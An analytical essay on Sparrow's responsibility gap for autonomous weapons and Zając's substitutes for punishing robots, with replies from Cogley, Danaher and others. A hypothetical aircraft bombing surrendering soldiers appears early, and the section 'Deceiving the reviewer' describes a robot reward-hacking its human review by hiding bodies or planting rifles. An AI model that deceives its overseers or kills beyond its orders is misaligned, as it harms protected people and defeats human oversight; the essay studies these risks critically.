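# Zając's "Punishing Robots" and Sparrow's responsibility gap for autonomous weapons

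## Sparrow's argument that nobody can answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who should answer when such a weapon does something that would count as a war crime if a soldier did it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible, and that armies therefore must not use these weapons. In *Punishing Robots* (2020), Maciek Zając accepted much of that reasoning but disputed what Sparrow concluded from the fact that nobody can punish a machine.

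Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons, have made it plain that they want to surrender, and threaten nobody. The aircraft attacks with full knowledge of the situation, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. It also has reasons for attacking. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten other troops looking on, or it wanted to test its weapons or avenge robots lost in an earlier battle. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an artificial intelligence does it.

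A footnote makes the example more realistic by explaining that the machine need not represent its reasons in terms such as revenge. Its programmers may have given it ordinary military objectives, such as preserving friendly forces, lowering enemy morale and gathering data on new ordnance, and it may bomb the column because it calculates that doing so best serves those objectives overall.

### What Sparrow means by autonomy

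People use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. A fire-and-forget missile can, to some extent, pursue its target without anyone guiding it, but Sparrow thinks such missiles raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The weapon he has in mind acts on its own internal states, which function as beliefs, desires and values, and it forms and revises them as it learns from experience. Its programmers give it rules, but in important circumstances they cannot predict what it will do. Random behavior would not make it autonomous, because it has to act for reasons of its own.

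This is much more than the usual definition requires. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, finds that most writers require only that the weapon select and engage targets without further human intervention. Weapons that meet this lower standard have already killed people. *AI Is killing autonomously* (Asser Institute, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, after software had identified the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." On that description, the swarm looks more like a barrage than like a pilot who decides to bomb prisoners.

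Sparrow would probably agree. In a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he said that a person who flies a drone by remote control is responsible for the killing. He compared a robot that merely reacts to its surroundings to a landmine, for which whoever laid it, ordered it or designed it is responsible. He thought this held even for a robot with a very sophisticated computer, as long as the robot plainly lacked consciousness and volition. *Killer Robots* concerned only robots that we would want to say had themselves decided to kill, and no military robot in 2010 was close to that. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) went further and conceded that his argument about responsibility probably depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the ordinary definition provides. Anyone who wants to apply the 2007 argument to the Bakhmut drones would first have to show that the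 drones can do more than recognise targets.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's problem is usually called a responsibility gap, though his paper does not use the term. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does serious harm and we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias had already coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), with mostly civilian machines in mind. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. If blamed, the manufacturer can fairly reply that the lift system had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory.

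Matthias attributes the responsibility gap to a loss of control. We normally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it does not. But mistakes are part of how a machine works when it learns on the job by trial and error, and Matthias argues that neither party controls such a machine well enough to answer for them. He does not think society can realistically give up these machines, and he calls for some way of dealing with the gap in law and moral practice. Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, recommends giving them up.

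### The argument in steps

Sparrow's reasoning comes to this:

1. A war is fought justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for each death in it.
2. We cannot justly hold the designers of an autonomous weapon responsible for the deaths it chooses to cause.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander who sent it responsible for them either.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible.
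5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow never states the fifth step, that nobody else could be responsible. His argument works by elimination, so it needs a complete list of candidates, but he considers only the designers, the commander and the machine, and leaves out others such as states.

The first premise concerns moral and legal responsibility, which is more than having caused a death. Sparrow presents such responsibility as a requirement of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in war, or perhaps as a precondition for applying its rules. For example, we can apply the rule that combatants must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets only if we can attribute an attack to someone.

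He gives two grounds for the premise. The first is respect for the enemy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. We treat enemy soldiers "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them. Their relatives, too, are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and what the reasons were. The second ground is consequences. If nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecution becomes pointless, and Sparrow expects this to have a disastrous effect on how armies fight.

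One of these grounds can weaken while another remains. If something other than the threat of prosecution reliably kept a weapon from committing atrocities, the worry about consequences would shrink, but the family of someone it did kill would still have nobody to answer for the death.

Taken literally, the premise is also stricter than the position Sparrow defends. He grants that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody will be responsible for a particular death. He calls these cases regrettable failures of justice. But he rules out weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he suggests that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

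Sparrow agrees that having a person approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts that this arrangement would last. When he contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project that the press had described as building a robot army, the manager insisted that a person would approve every strike. But air combat may soon leave less time for a decision than a person needs, and the communications link between weapon and overseer is an obvious target for an enemy. Once one country does without the overseer, the rest will have a powerful incentive to follow. Approval may also involve little human judgment, since a fighter pilot who fires at an icon because software has marked it as hostile is relying on the software's decision.

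### Designers and commanders

Sparrow says it is fair to blame the designers if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. His more important reason for not blaming the designers is that a weapon that learns from its surroundings may make choices that reflect its experience as much as its original program. The designers could neither predict nor control those choices. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

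The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility, and armed forces prefer this answer. When an artillery shell lands off target and kills the wrong people, we hold the officer who ordered the shot responsible because the officer accepted that risk. The same reasoning might apply to an officer who orders the use of an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow replies that the comparison with artillery might well hold if autonomy were only unpredictability. But then a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable, and its makers advertise that it hits the intended target more often than a "dumb" weapon does. So its autonomy must consist in choosing its targets, under orders that influence what it does without determining it. The aircraft in Sparrow's case goes wrong because it decided to, whereas a stray shell goes wrong because of wind or a worn barrel. The more truly the weapon decides, the more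 we would be punishing an officer for a decision that someone or something else made.

Sparrow does not explain how a machine's orders could fail to determine its actions, in a sense beyond our being unable to predict them. He admits that this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious" because free will is too large a subject for the paper. He can fairly postpone the question, but his exclusion of the commander from responsibility depends on the answer. Zając does not dispute either exclusion for genuinely autonomous systems, but other critics do.

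### Could anyone punish a machine?

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow finds it hard to take seriously the idea of trying a robot for war crimes, but he wants more than an intuition, so he asks what would follow from holding one responsible. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. If we cannot imagine punishing a thing, it makes no sense to call it guilty. The test is whether punishment would be appropriate, not whether it can be carried out, so a murderer who escapes abroad is still guilty.

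The case for punishing robots is stronger than one might expect. A robot clever enough to fight would probably have internal states that function as desires, and some structure that moves it to pursue them. Frustrating those desires might then punish it. An army could punish a machine of roughly human intellect in more ways. If the machine earned wages for its service and had projects of its own to spend them on, the army could dock its pay for minor offences. For more serious ones, the army could confine it physically or through its programming. It could also damage the machine, or send shocks through the electrodes that sense damage in combat. For a war crime, it could destroy the machine.

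Sparrow accepts that we could do all of this and that it might satisfy a need for revenge, but he denies that that alone would make it punishment. Punishment has to produce the right response in its object, and he assumes that on the most plausible theories the offender, or at least someone contemplating the punishment, must suffer.

Sparrow acknowledges that this is an assumption and supports it in a footnote on the purposes of punishment. Retribution, which makes offenders suffer because their offence deserves it, seems to require suffering. Deterrence, which discourages an act by attaching a penalty to it, "also suggests" such a requirement. Rehabilitation, which changes offenders so that they no longer tend to offend, may or may not require suffering. Zając challenges the remark about deterrence most strongly, and Sparrow makes it in a single sentence without an argument.

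For Sparrow, the machine's suffering must also be of a kind that we find morally compelling. If a grieving relative asked whether the machine had been punished enough, we could not just answer that its gears were grinding for want of oil, or that it had been unable to go online and play chess in its spare time. Sparrow would not count these as real suffering. It would have to make sense for someone to feel sympathy for the machine, or remorse if its pain turned out to be unnecessary. And if we learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine we punished and owed it compensation.

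Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard, though he does not try to prove it in *Killer Robots*. He refers instead to an earlier paper, *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), which describes a machine like a filing cabinet with rows of flashing lights. Its engineer explains which patterns mean pain and which mean happiness, and we adjust how we treat it. Then she comes back and tells us she had been consulting the wrong manual. From then on, Sparrow argues, nothing about the machine's behaviour or construction could settle what it feels, or whether it feels anything. We see other people's pain in their faces and bodies rather than inferring it from evidence. A lifelike robot face would not remove the doubt, since we could always ask how its makers had designed it to behave.

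Many philosophers would reject this strong view. Functionalists, for example, hold that a state is pain because of what it does, whatever the creature is made of. But the 2007 argument requires only that the weapons armies are likely to field in the foreseeable future will not suffer in a way that makes such claims on us.

If one did, we could hold it responsible, and the responsibility gap would close. But the machine would then be a moral patient, meaning that its interests would matter morally for its own sake. Sparrow goes further and calls it a full "moral person". Armies want these machines so that they can fight without risking their soldiers' lives, but such a machine would itself be one of their soldiers, and its destruction ought to trouble us as much as a human death.

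### Child soldiers

Early in the paper, Sparrow says that autonomy and moral responsibility go together, and that when an act really originates in an agent, nobody else can be responsible for it. He uses this principle to excuse the designers and the commander, but it seems to imply that the machine is responsible, which he has just denied. The comparison with parents doesn't resolve this conflict, because grown children are responsible for their own actions.

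So Sparrow turns to the example of child soldiers. Children make a wide range of decisions and are far more autonomous than any robot that existed in 2007. The adults who order them into battle do not control what they do there. But it is not appropriate to punish children, because they do not grasp the full moral meaning of their acts and so cannot connect the punishment with the crime. Sparrow holds that when a child army kills civilians, as happened in Angola and Liberia, nobody is responsible for those deaths. In the interview, he adds that even the person who conscripts the children seems to be responsible only for conscripting them, not for what they then do.

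The issue is that a child assassin, unlike a bomb, can choose to act otherwise. As with artillery, unreliability is not the issue, since the child might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

Sparrow describes a range of agents between mere tools and full moral agents, with blurred boundaries at both ends. Below this range are things with little or no autonomy, and whoever uses them is responsible for the results. Above it are agents who are responsible for their own acts, whom we may punish, and who have moral claims on us. Agents within the range are too independent for us to trace their acts back to the people who set them going, but too limited to be responsible themselves. Sparrow can easily imagine machines becoming autonomous enough to enter this range, but finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents. He thinks that in practice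 we pretend the range is empty, and that armies would do so by holding the commanding officer responsible for whatever the weapon does. Someone would then be held responsible for the enemy dead, but the officer might be punished for something they could not control.

If one accepts what Sparrow says about children, the comparison shows that such a range exists, but it is weaker support for placing machines in it. Children lack moral understanding but can suffer and be punished, whereas Sparrow's machine may understand the laws of war very well but cannot suffer. The case for grouping it with children therefore depends on his claim that punishment requires suffering.

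## Zając's substitutes for punishment, and whether they would work

In *Punishing Robots*, Zając argues that armies can achieve nearly all the aims of punishment in robots by other means. He does not claim that machines can suffer. Writers on punishment commonly give it four functions: incapacitation (making an offender unable to offend again), rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. Zając holds that substitutes can achieve the first three in robots more reliably than punishment achieves them in people. Only retribution has no substitute, and he thinks its absence matters little.

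The title "Punishing Robots" is therefore misleading, since Zając says his substitutes work "without making [robots] sentient or attempting to punish them". *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) does defend punishing machines. It argues that engineers should build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to human blame, that such robots would be blameworthy for their crimes, and that we would have reasons to punish them.

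Zając wrote the seven-page paper as a doctoral student at the University of Warsaw. It appeared in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2020 (volume 19, issue 4), according to *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the wider debate, and *Maciej Zając*, his staff page at IFiS PAN, part of the Polish Academy of Sciences. It seems to have drawn no substantial published reply. *Responsibility Gaps* lists it among works on automated warfare without discussing its argument, and Oimann's survey leaves it out. Oimann does reject Daniel Tigard's similar suggestion that we can in a sense punish a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. But she objects to treating the machine as a genuine moral agent, which Zając doesn't do.

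### What Zając accepts and what he disputes

Zając accepts Sparrow's reasons for excusing the designers and the commander. He also accepts that holding someone responsible for war crimes means making them liable to punishment. Sparrow thinks it matters that we cannot punish a robot, but Zając disagrees. He argues that this could matter only if nothing can discipline a robot except the kinds of thing that discipline people, or if retribution is critically important to the law of armed conflict, and he thinks both assumptions are false.

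Zając's opening pages show why he finds this enough. He says the person we hold responsible must have enough influence over the robot to restrain it out of fear of legal and moral sanctions. That makes responsibility largely a way of controlling behavior, so if something else controls the robot just as well, we lose little by having nobody to punish. But controlling the robot does not address Sparrow's other concern, which is what we owe the enemy dead and their families.

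### Switching off and retraining

An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off or destroying it. Zając thinks this is uncontroversial, but he writes as if the offender were a single robot. Imprisoning a murderer also contains his disposition to murder, whereas an army may load the same software into a thousand aircraft. If one of them bombs prisoners, disabling it leaves the other 999 as likely to do the same as they were before. To incapacitate the offender, the army would have to ground the whole fleet, perhaps in the middle of a war. However, one successful correction could fix every aircraft at once.

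Rehabilitating a robot means reprogramming or retraining it. In a footnote, Zając concedes that this may be impossible for some "black-box" algorithms, which people cannot readily interpret. The army might then have to decommission the robot for good, a flaw he thinks users might accept. But decommissioning would only incapacitate the robot, so the aim of rehabilitation would not be met.

Where retraining is possible, the army still has to check whether it worked. Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, proposed a moratorium on learning during combat, because a machine that changes its own algorithms in the field could pick up behavior that nobody has tested for legality. The moratorium would help keep a retrained robot from returning to its old behavior, and would remove much of what made Sparrow's weapon unpredictable to its designers. Even then, Zając (2024) suspects that many weapons built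 with machine learning will fail realistic tests of compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that for a time perhaps no design will pass.

### Deterrence without suffering

Switching off or retraining a robot happens only after a crime, so neither can prevent a first atrocity. Zając therefore still needs a substitute for deterrence, which he calls the most important function of punishment.

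Zając agrees that every deterrent we now use on people depends on some kind of suffering, including shame, guilt, regret and loneliness as well as physical pain. But he thinks deterrence can work without suffering, because an agent that pursues a goal will avoid whatever makes the goal less likely, even if it feels nothing when it fails. A chess program protects its queen for this reason. Any robot that is useful in combat will pursue goals too, so if commanders can set those goals and attach conditions to them, they can ensure that a robot that commits an atrocity fails to achieve its goal. Zając calls this a threat of goal frustration.

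Zając remarks that Sparrow does not seem to envision deterrence without suffering, which is only partly fair. Sparrow did consider frustrating a robot's desires, but only as a punishment, and he dropped the idea because the robot would not suffer. He did not ask whether the threat of frustration might change the robot's behavior anyway. If it would, deterrence does not need suffering, and Zając is right on this point.

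### Four orders for clearing a house

Zając illustrates the idea with a robot that has to clear a house of armed opponents when there may be unarmed people inside. He considers four orders, which he numbers 1, 2, 2b and 3:

- **No deaths (1):** clear the house without killing any unarmed person.
- **Three deaths (2):** clear the house without killing more than three unarmed people.
- **Review (2b):** clear the house, knowing that if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90% chance that the mission will count as a failure.
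- **Shoot everyone (3):** shoot every human in the house.

Zając expects the earliest autonomous weapons to understand only orders like "shoot everyone", because they may be unable to tell an armed person from an unarmed one. Such a machine can't be deterred, just as a grenade can't. He thinks it also raises no new moral problem, because it is an indiscriminate weapon that should be used only where its inability to tell people apart does no harm, and the commander who uses it bears the full blame.

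The other three orders require a much more capable robot. Zając sees a problem only with the three-death order, but the other two have problems that he does not discuss.

#### No deaths

Zając says the no-deaths order would produce perfect compliance if the robot had no other purpose at the time and understood that meeting only one half of the order is a complete failure. Killing an unarmed person could then never help it succeed. He calls this prevention, not deterrence, and thinks the difference does not matter ethically or legally.

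But this works only if the robot knows who is behind the door. Suppose it can throw a grenade into a room, which is certain to kill any gunman there but has a 20% chance of also killing someone unarmed. Or it can go in and look, which endangers nobody unarmed but gives a gunman a 30% chance of destroying it. The robot throws the grenade, because that gives it an 80% chance of carrying out its order, compared with 70% if it goes in. The order treats killing an unarmed person and losing the robot as equally bad failures.

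The robot can also fail only once, because after one unarmed person has died it can no longer carry out the order, and ten more deaths would not make its failure any worse. The same holds if it is too badly damaged to finish clearing the house. At that point it has no particular reason to kill anyone, but the order no longer gives it a reason not to. A soldier who has murdered one prisoner, by contrast, can usually still expect a heavier sentence for murdering several.

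#### Three deaths

Zając reasons that a robot under the three-death order will spare people when it can, because it may need its allowance of deaths later. He calls this "deterrence par excellence".

Zając gives a counterexample in a footnote. A house has four rooms, with three civilians in each. The robot clears three rooms without killing any of them, then throws grenades into the last one. It is still allowed to kill three people, and there is no later room to save that allowance for. He calls this wanton and disproportionate, since the robot has just shown that it can clear rooms without killing civilians. He answers that people should supervise the robot as far as they can and reset its orders as events unfold. He adds that a robot with this failing may still be the best of the flawed options available.

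Resetting the order would solve the problem in his example, because a commander could cut the allowance to zero before the last room. But the commander would have to follow the fight almost room by room, which is the kind of close supervision Sparrow expected armies to give up.

Someone also has to choose the number. Three civilian deaths might be proportionate if the house controls a vital bridge, but plainly excessive if it contains one lookout. In the summary of a research grant, Zając says algorithms handle such questions poorly because they lack a general understanding of how the world works, so people have to program the answers in beforehand. He admits that our present standards for those answers are vague.

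#### Review

Zając's review order changes the robot's goal to having a human reviewer declare its mission a success. He compares the robot to a dog that would rather be called a good boy than fetch the ball successfully. He says the robot will not kill an unarmed person unless its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10%.

That figure depends on an assumption he does not state. Let *p* be the robot's chance of clearing the house without an unarmed death, and *q* its chance of clearing the house if it is willing to kill unarmed people. If it spares them, its chance of a favorable verdict is *p*. If it kills, it has to clear the house and then also escape the 90% penalty, so its chance is 0.1*q*. It therefore kills when

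0.1*q* > *p*.

Zając's 10% threshold is correct if killing guarantees that the robot clears the house (*q* = 1). If killing gives it only a 60% chance, the threshold drops to 6%, so the order restrains the robot more than he claims.

But the robot will fall below the threshold in the houses where unarmed people most need protection. If gunmen are sheltering behind the residents, *p* might be 3% and *q* 90%, so the robot compares 9% with 3% and shoots. Because the penalty is the same for one death as for twenty, it gives a robot that has decided to kill one resident no reason to spare the others if killing them makes the job any easier.

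Careful drafting could fix part of this problem. For example, each unarmed death could cut the robot's chance of a favorable verdict to a tenth of what it had been, leaving 10% after one death and 1% after two. After the first death, the robot would compare 0.01*q* with 0.1*p*, where *p* and *q* are now its chances from that point on. This is the same test as before, so the robot would be as reluctant to kill a second person as it was to kill the first. But if it cannot clear the house, *p* and *q* are both zero, and the lower chance of a favorable verdict would not deter it from killing.

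### Deceiving the reviewer

So far the reviewer has known everything that happened in the house. Zając notes that his review order could lead to "wire-heading", in which a machine hacks its own reward, but he does not believe this would be a serious danger at the level of AI he has in mind.

Wire-heading is an extreme form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. A robot can hack its reward without changing its own code, for example by burying a body under rubble or planting a rifle beside it. Suppose reviewers fail 90% of the missions in which they discover an unarmed death, but the robot has a 50% chance of hiding the death from them. Killing then leads to a bad verdict only 45% of the time. If killing also guarantees that the robot clears the house, it will now kill whenever *p* is below 55%, up from 10% before.

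A crude machine could not cheat the review, but the review order already requires a robot that can tell armed people from unarmed ones and estimate how a human reviewer will judge its mission. A machine that understood the review well enough to be influenced by it would probably understand it well enough to cheat. Soldiers hide their crimes too, so the robot may be no worse than a soldier in this respect. But the possibility of cheating weakens Zając's claim that his substitutes are more reliable than punishment.

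### Is this deterrence at all?

If you tell a taxi driver to reach the airport without using toll roads, avoiding them is part of the job, and you haven't deterred the driver from anything. The no-deaths order works the same way, as Zając more or less agrees. The three-death order resembles a fixed budget, which people spend carefully without anyone threatening them. The review order comes closest to ordinary deterrence, because someone judges the robot afterwards and may penalize it.

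Zając could reply that the label doesn't matter as long as fewer people die, and that seems right for a single well-drafted order. But soldiers face legal punishment for whole classes of acts, including acts their commander forgot to forbid and some the commander ordered. A soldier told only to clear the house therefore still has a reason not to shoot prisoners, while Zając's robot has such a reason only if somebody has written it into the order.

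Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A commander could have forbidden this in advance, since killing soldiers who have surrendered is a well-known war crime. Even a ban on killing unarmed people would have covered these soldiers, who had laid down their weapons, but it would fit the law badly. It would protect an unarmed enemy soldier driving a supply truck, whom the law generally allows armies to attack, and it would not protect one who raises his hands with a rifle still on his back. The commander could instead order the aircraft to obey the law of armed conflict, but the aircraft would then have to work out for itself what the law requires, and the order would not make it any better at that.

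Whether Zając's method would work also depends on why Sparrow's aircraft dropped the bomb. If it was pursuing ordinary military objectives, the method suits the case well, because a new condition in its orders would change its calculation. If it wanted revenge, it had a purpose its commander never gave it, and Zając promised perfect compliance only from a robot with no purpose besides its order.

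He also accepts Sparrow's claim that orders influence an autonomous weapon without determining what it does. This is hard to reconcile with perfect compliance. A robot that reliably obeyed the no-deaths order would be less autonomous than the weapon Sparrow described, and the case for excusing its commander would be weaker.

The machines in Zając's later examples have simpler decisions to make. In 2024 he defended unmanned fighters that attack only aircraft, inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. He argues that every enemy aircraft there is a lawful target, so the fighter has no unarmed bystanders to avoid harming. In *Beyond Deadlock* he proposed a renewable moratorium on using autonomous weapons to target people. The weapons could still attack tanks, warships and warplanes, or targets that a commander had explicitly marked. One of his reasons was the outcry that would follow if a machine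 shot an enemy who was surrendering. Under the moratorium, armies could not send a robot into a house to decide for itself whom to shoot.

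## Retribution, blame and what is owed to the victims

In *Punishing Robots* Zając gives three reasons why it should not trouble us much that nobody can take retribution on a robot.

### Zając's case against retribution

He starts with the purpose of the law of armed conflict, which he thinks is to prevent unnecessary harm, not to deliver "cosmic justice to everyone involved". His example is the principle that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in battle, whichever side is in the wrong. A soldier who obeys this law in a war of aggression commits no war crime, even if he deserves blame for taking part.

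But this principle protects only soldiers who keep the rules. A soldier who shoots prisoners is a war criminal whichever side he fights for, and Zając writes that failing to hold war criminals accountable is a breach of the law. He could say that the law demands trials only because they deter, but that fits some prosecutions poorly. Germany has tried former concentration camp staff in their nineties, and deterrence does not seem to be the main reason people support those trials.

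Zając also doubts that retribution has much value apart from deterrence. He thinks we should welcome a way to prevent crimes without making anyone suffer. That seems right about robots, since few people would want engineers to make a weapon capable of feeling pain just so that an army could punish it.

For support he cites the philosopher Gregg Caruso, who places the burden of proof on anyone who harms people because they deserve it. Caruso holds that this requires very good grounds for thinking that those people have the kind of free will that desert requires, and that nobody has such grounds. This is a reason not to make people suffer, but we learn less from it about what retribution would be worth if someone did deserve it. If we went further and concluded that nobody ever deserves blame, human war criminals would be no more blameworthy than robots, and Sparrow's demand for a responsible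 person would rule out every war, at least as Sparrow understands responsibility.

Finally, Zając argues that even if retribution has some value in itself, reducing the suffering in war matters more, and autonomous weapons could do that, for example by sparing soldiers. On his view, if even one type of weapon, used in one way by one army, reduced that suffering, its inability to undergo retribution would be no reason to oppose it. He adds that nations often let the guilty go for the sake of peace. His main example is Emperor Hirohito, whom the Allies never tried after the Second World War, and he also mentions authoritarian rulers who gave up power peacefully in return for immunity. He notes that these bargains may also sacrifice some deterrence. If so, they strengthen his case, because people accepted them anyway.

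### Amnesties still leave someone to name

An amnesty spares a person who is, or may be, responsible. The authorities can still name that person and publish what he did. They can even make confession a condition of the amnesty, as South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission did. The families of the dead don't see him punished, but they may learn who gave the order and why. If Sparrow is right about the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons, there is no responsible person to name or pardon.

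This difference helps Zając's case on retribution. People who believe in retribution object when the guilty escape punishment, which cannot happen where nobody is guilty. John Danaher concedes this about harm done by robots in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). So Hirohito's immunity should bother a believer in retribution more than a robot's crime does, though the robot's crime may bother the families more.

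Timing matters too. Governments grant amnesties after the crimes, usually to end a war or dictatorship that would otherwise go on killing people, whereas an army that fields autonomous weapons accepts beforehand that nobody will answer for certain crimes. The army is more like a general who promises his troops immunity before they enter a town. Zając could reply that the general's promise removes a deterrent, while the orders Zając would give the robot supply one. But his argument would then depend on those orders working, and the comparison with Hirohito would add very little to it.

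It also matters whose lives the weapons save. Zając's main example of a benefit is fewer casualties among human soldiers, and the soldiers whom a robot replaces belong to the army that owns it. The enemy's dead and their families are the ones left with nobody to hold responsible. He mentions that more precise weapons could kill fewer civilians, which would spread the benefit more widely. Still, the enemy's families have not agreed to give up some justice for their own safety, as people do when they accept a peace settlement.

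### What the army owes the dead

Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for deaths in war rests partly on respect for the enemy. This is the most serious difficulty for Zając, because none of the four functions of punishment he lists covers that respect. Suppose that after the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, the army ensures that no aircraft of that type ever does the same again. Zając's substitutes would then have done all he asks of them, but the army still could not tell a widow who decided that her husband should die.

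His list also omits condemnation, which some philosophers place at the center of punishment. Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s that condemnation separates punishments from mere penalties, such as parking tickets. In one of his examples, which is close to Sparrow's, a pilot from one country fires on another country's plane over international waters, and the injured country will probably demand his punishment. By punishing him, his government disowns what he did. Retraining an aircraft is more like recalling a car with faulty brakes, which fixes the fault without condemning anyone.

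Antony Duff thinks of punishment as a message to the offender, who should come to see the wrong and repent of it. This requires an offender who can understand the message. Feinberg's theory requires less, because a government could do some of what he wants without any offender, by admitting the crime, denouncing it in public and paying compensation.

An army could also punish the machine symbolically. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, report that the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch accept that punishing an AI could express condemnation but conclude that its drawbacks would be too great.

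#### Zając's possible replies

*Punishing Robots* does not address the objection, but Zając (2020) discusses respect in *No Right To Mercy*, published the same year. There he examines the claim that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the soldiers they kill. He answers that our enemies' rights concern how we treat them, not what we think of them. We cannot inspect a soldier's thoughts, and he doubts that more than a tiny fraction of those who fought well in just wars ever had the full appreciation of human life that some critics demand. On his view, respecting an enemy in battle means obeying the law, which forbids needless killing, needless suffering and attacks on anyone who has surrendered. It is the people who write the rules who must appreciate the value of life. Sparrow also wants some personal relationship between the attacker and the target, and Zając replies that almost all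 modern combat lacks one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a machine feels nothing when it kills, but it does not deal with Sparrow's aircraft. *No Right To Mercy* assumes weapons that obey the law and attack lawful targets, whereas the aircraft bombs men who have surrendered. Zając says such men have an "absolute and unquestionable right" not to die at their enemy's hands. So the army has violated a right, and we need to know what it owes afterwards. Investigating the deaths, telling the families what happened and accepting responsibility are all ways of treating people, so Zając's own principle leaves room for the families' claim.

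He has a better reply, though he does not make it in these terms. A soldier who may have to surrender tomorrow probably cares more about surviving than about whether anyone could stand trial for killing him. If autonomous weapons killed fewer prisoners than human troops do, he might well prefer to surrender to the machines. It would be odd to claim that respect for him requires using human troops, who would be more likely to kill him. But this reply depends on how often the machines would kill prisoners, and we cannot yet have evidence about that for weapons as autonomous as the ones Sparrow describes. The reply also does not cancel what the army owes the family of a prisoner whom a machine does kill.

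### Cogley's punishment without suffering

Zac Cogley proposes the robot itself as the responsible party Sparrow asks for. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that any robot working among people will make mistakes and will need some way to learn from the criticism that follows. Cogley calls the internal state that does this "machine guilt". It need not be painful, but it must register that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and change how the robot rates similar acts in future.

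Cogley then considers the functions of blame, which include marking an act as wrong and telling the wrongdoer so, in the hope that the wrongdoer will admit it. Blaming a robot with machine guilt could serve both purposes, provided the robot can also report that it is revising its values. Cogley concludes that such a robot would deserve blame. He grants that we cannot, strictly speaking, punish something we cannot harm. But an army could still disable or destroy the robot in a way that expresses condemnation, which he calls "punishment*".

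Zając responds to the objection that punished robots would not suffer. Human offenders may need the pain of guilt to reform, but he thinks it is better if robots can reform without it, and that if we only wanted to hurt somebody, we were wrong to want that.

Cogley does not discuss Zając's paper, but both have in mind weapons that cannot suffer, both think punishment can have its useful effects without suffering, and neither much regrets the loss of retribution. They differ over whether the robot is to blame. Zając's robot spares civilians because killing them would spoil its mission, and it would spare sheep for the same reason if ordered to. Cogley's robot has to represent the killing as wrong, so Cogley can offer victims' families a culprit and an admission of fault, which Zając cannot. He argues that punishing* robots for war crimes would show our enemies that we take their lives seriously.

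The families probably should not be content with this. The army that killed their relatives also had the machine built to be capable of guilt, and could have had it built to admit to anything. Cogley himself says engineers could design the robot to revise its values as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Punishment* would then add nothing to its reform. It would still express the army's condemnation, but the army could condemn the bombing whether or not the aircraft could understand the condemnation.

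Cogley also uses "deserve" in a fairly modest sense, on which a wrongdoer deserves blame when blame directed at them can properly serve its function. Sparrow requires more, since he thinks we must be able to feel that we have seriously wronged a machine if we punish it by mistake. Cogley says his argument does not cover present weapons or those likely in the near future.

### The public wish to see someone punished

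Danaher predicts a "retribution gap", in which people will want to see someone punished for the harm robots do, but nobody will deserve the punishment. He sets military cases aside and focuses on more everyday machines, such as self-driving cars. He cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even when they say they favor deterrence. Fining or dissolving a company often fails to satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer.

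Danaher expects three effects. First, people may blame scapegoats, such as programmers who did nothing wrong, and manufacturers may design robots that attract blame the company ought to bear. Second, people may lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody, and some may take the law into their own hands. Third, the public may become more willing to listen to critics of retribution. Zając would presumably welcome the third effect, but the first two are harms he does not consider.

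Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that people should learn to control the urge for retribution. Following the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, he argues that anger makes us feel that wrongdoers ought to suffer whatever the consequences, but that it evolved because punishing people had useful consequences. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that punishment has any value apart from those consequences. Kraaijeveld suggests training ourselves with a plan: if I hear that a robot has caused harm and I can find nobody to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response.

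Kraaijeveld's example of the danger comes from Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tires, though Waymo had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. He admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution.

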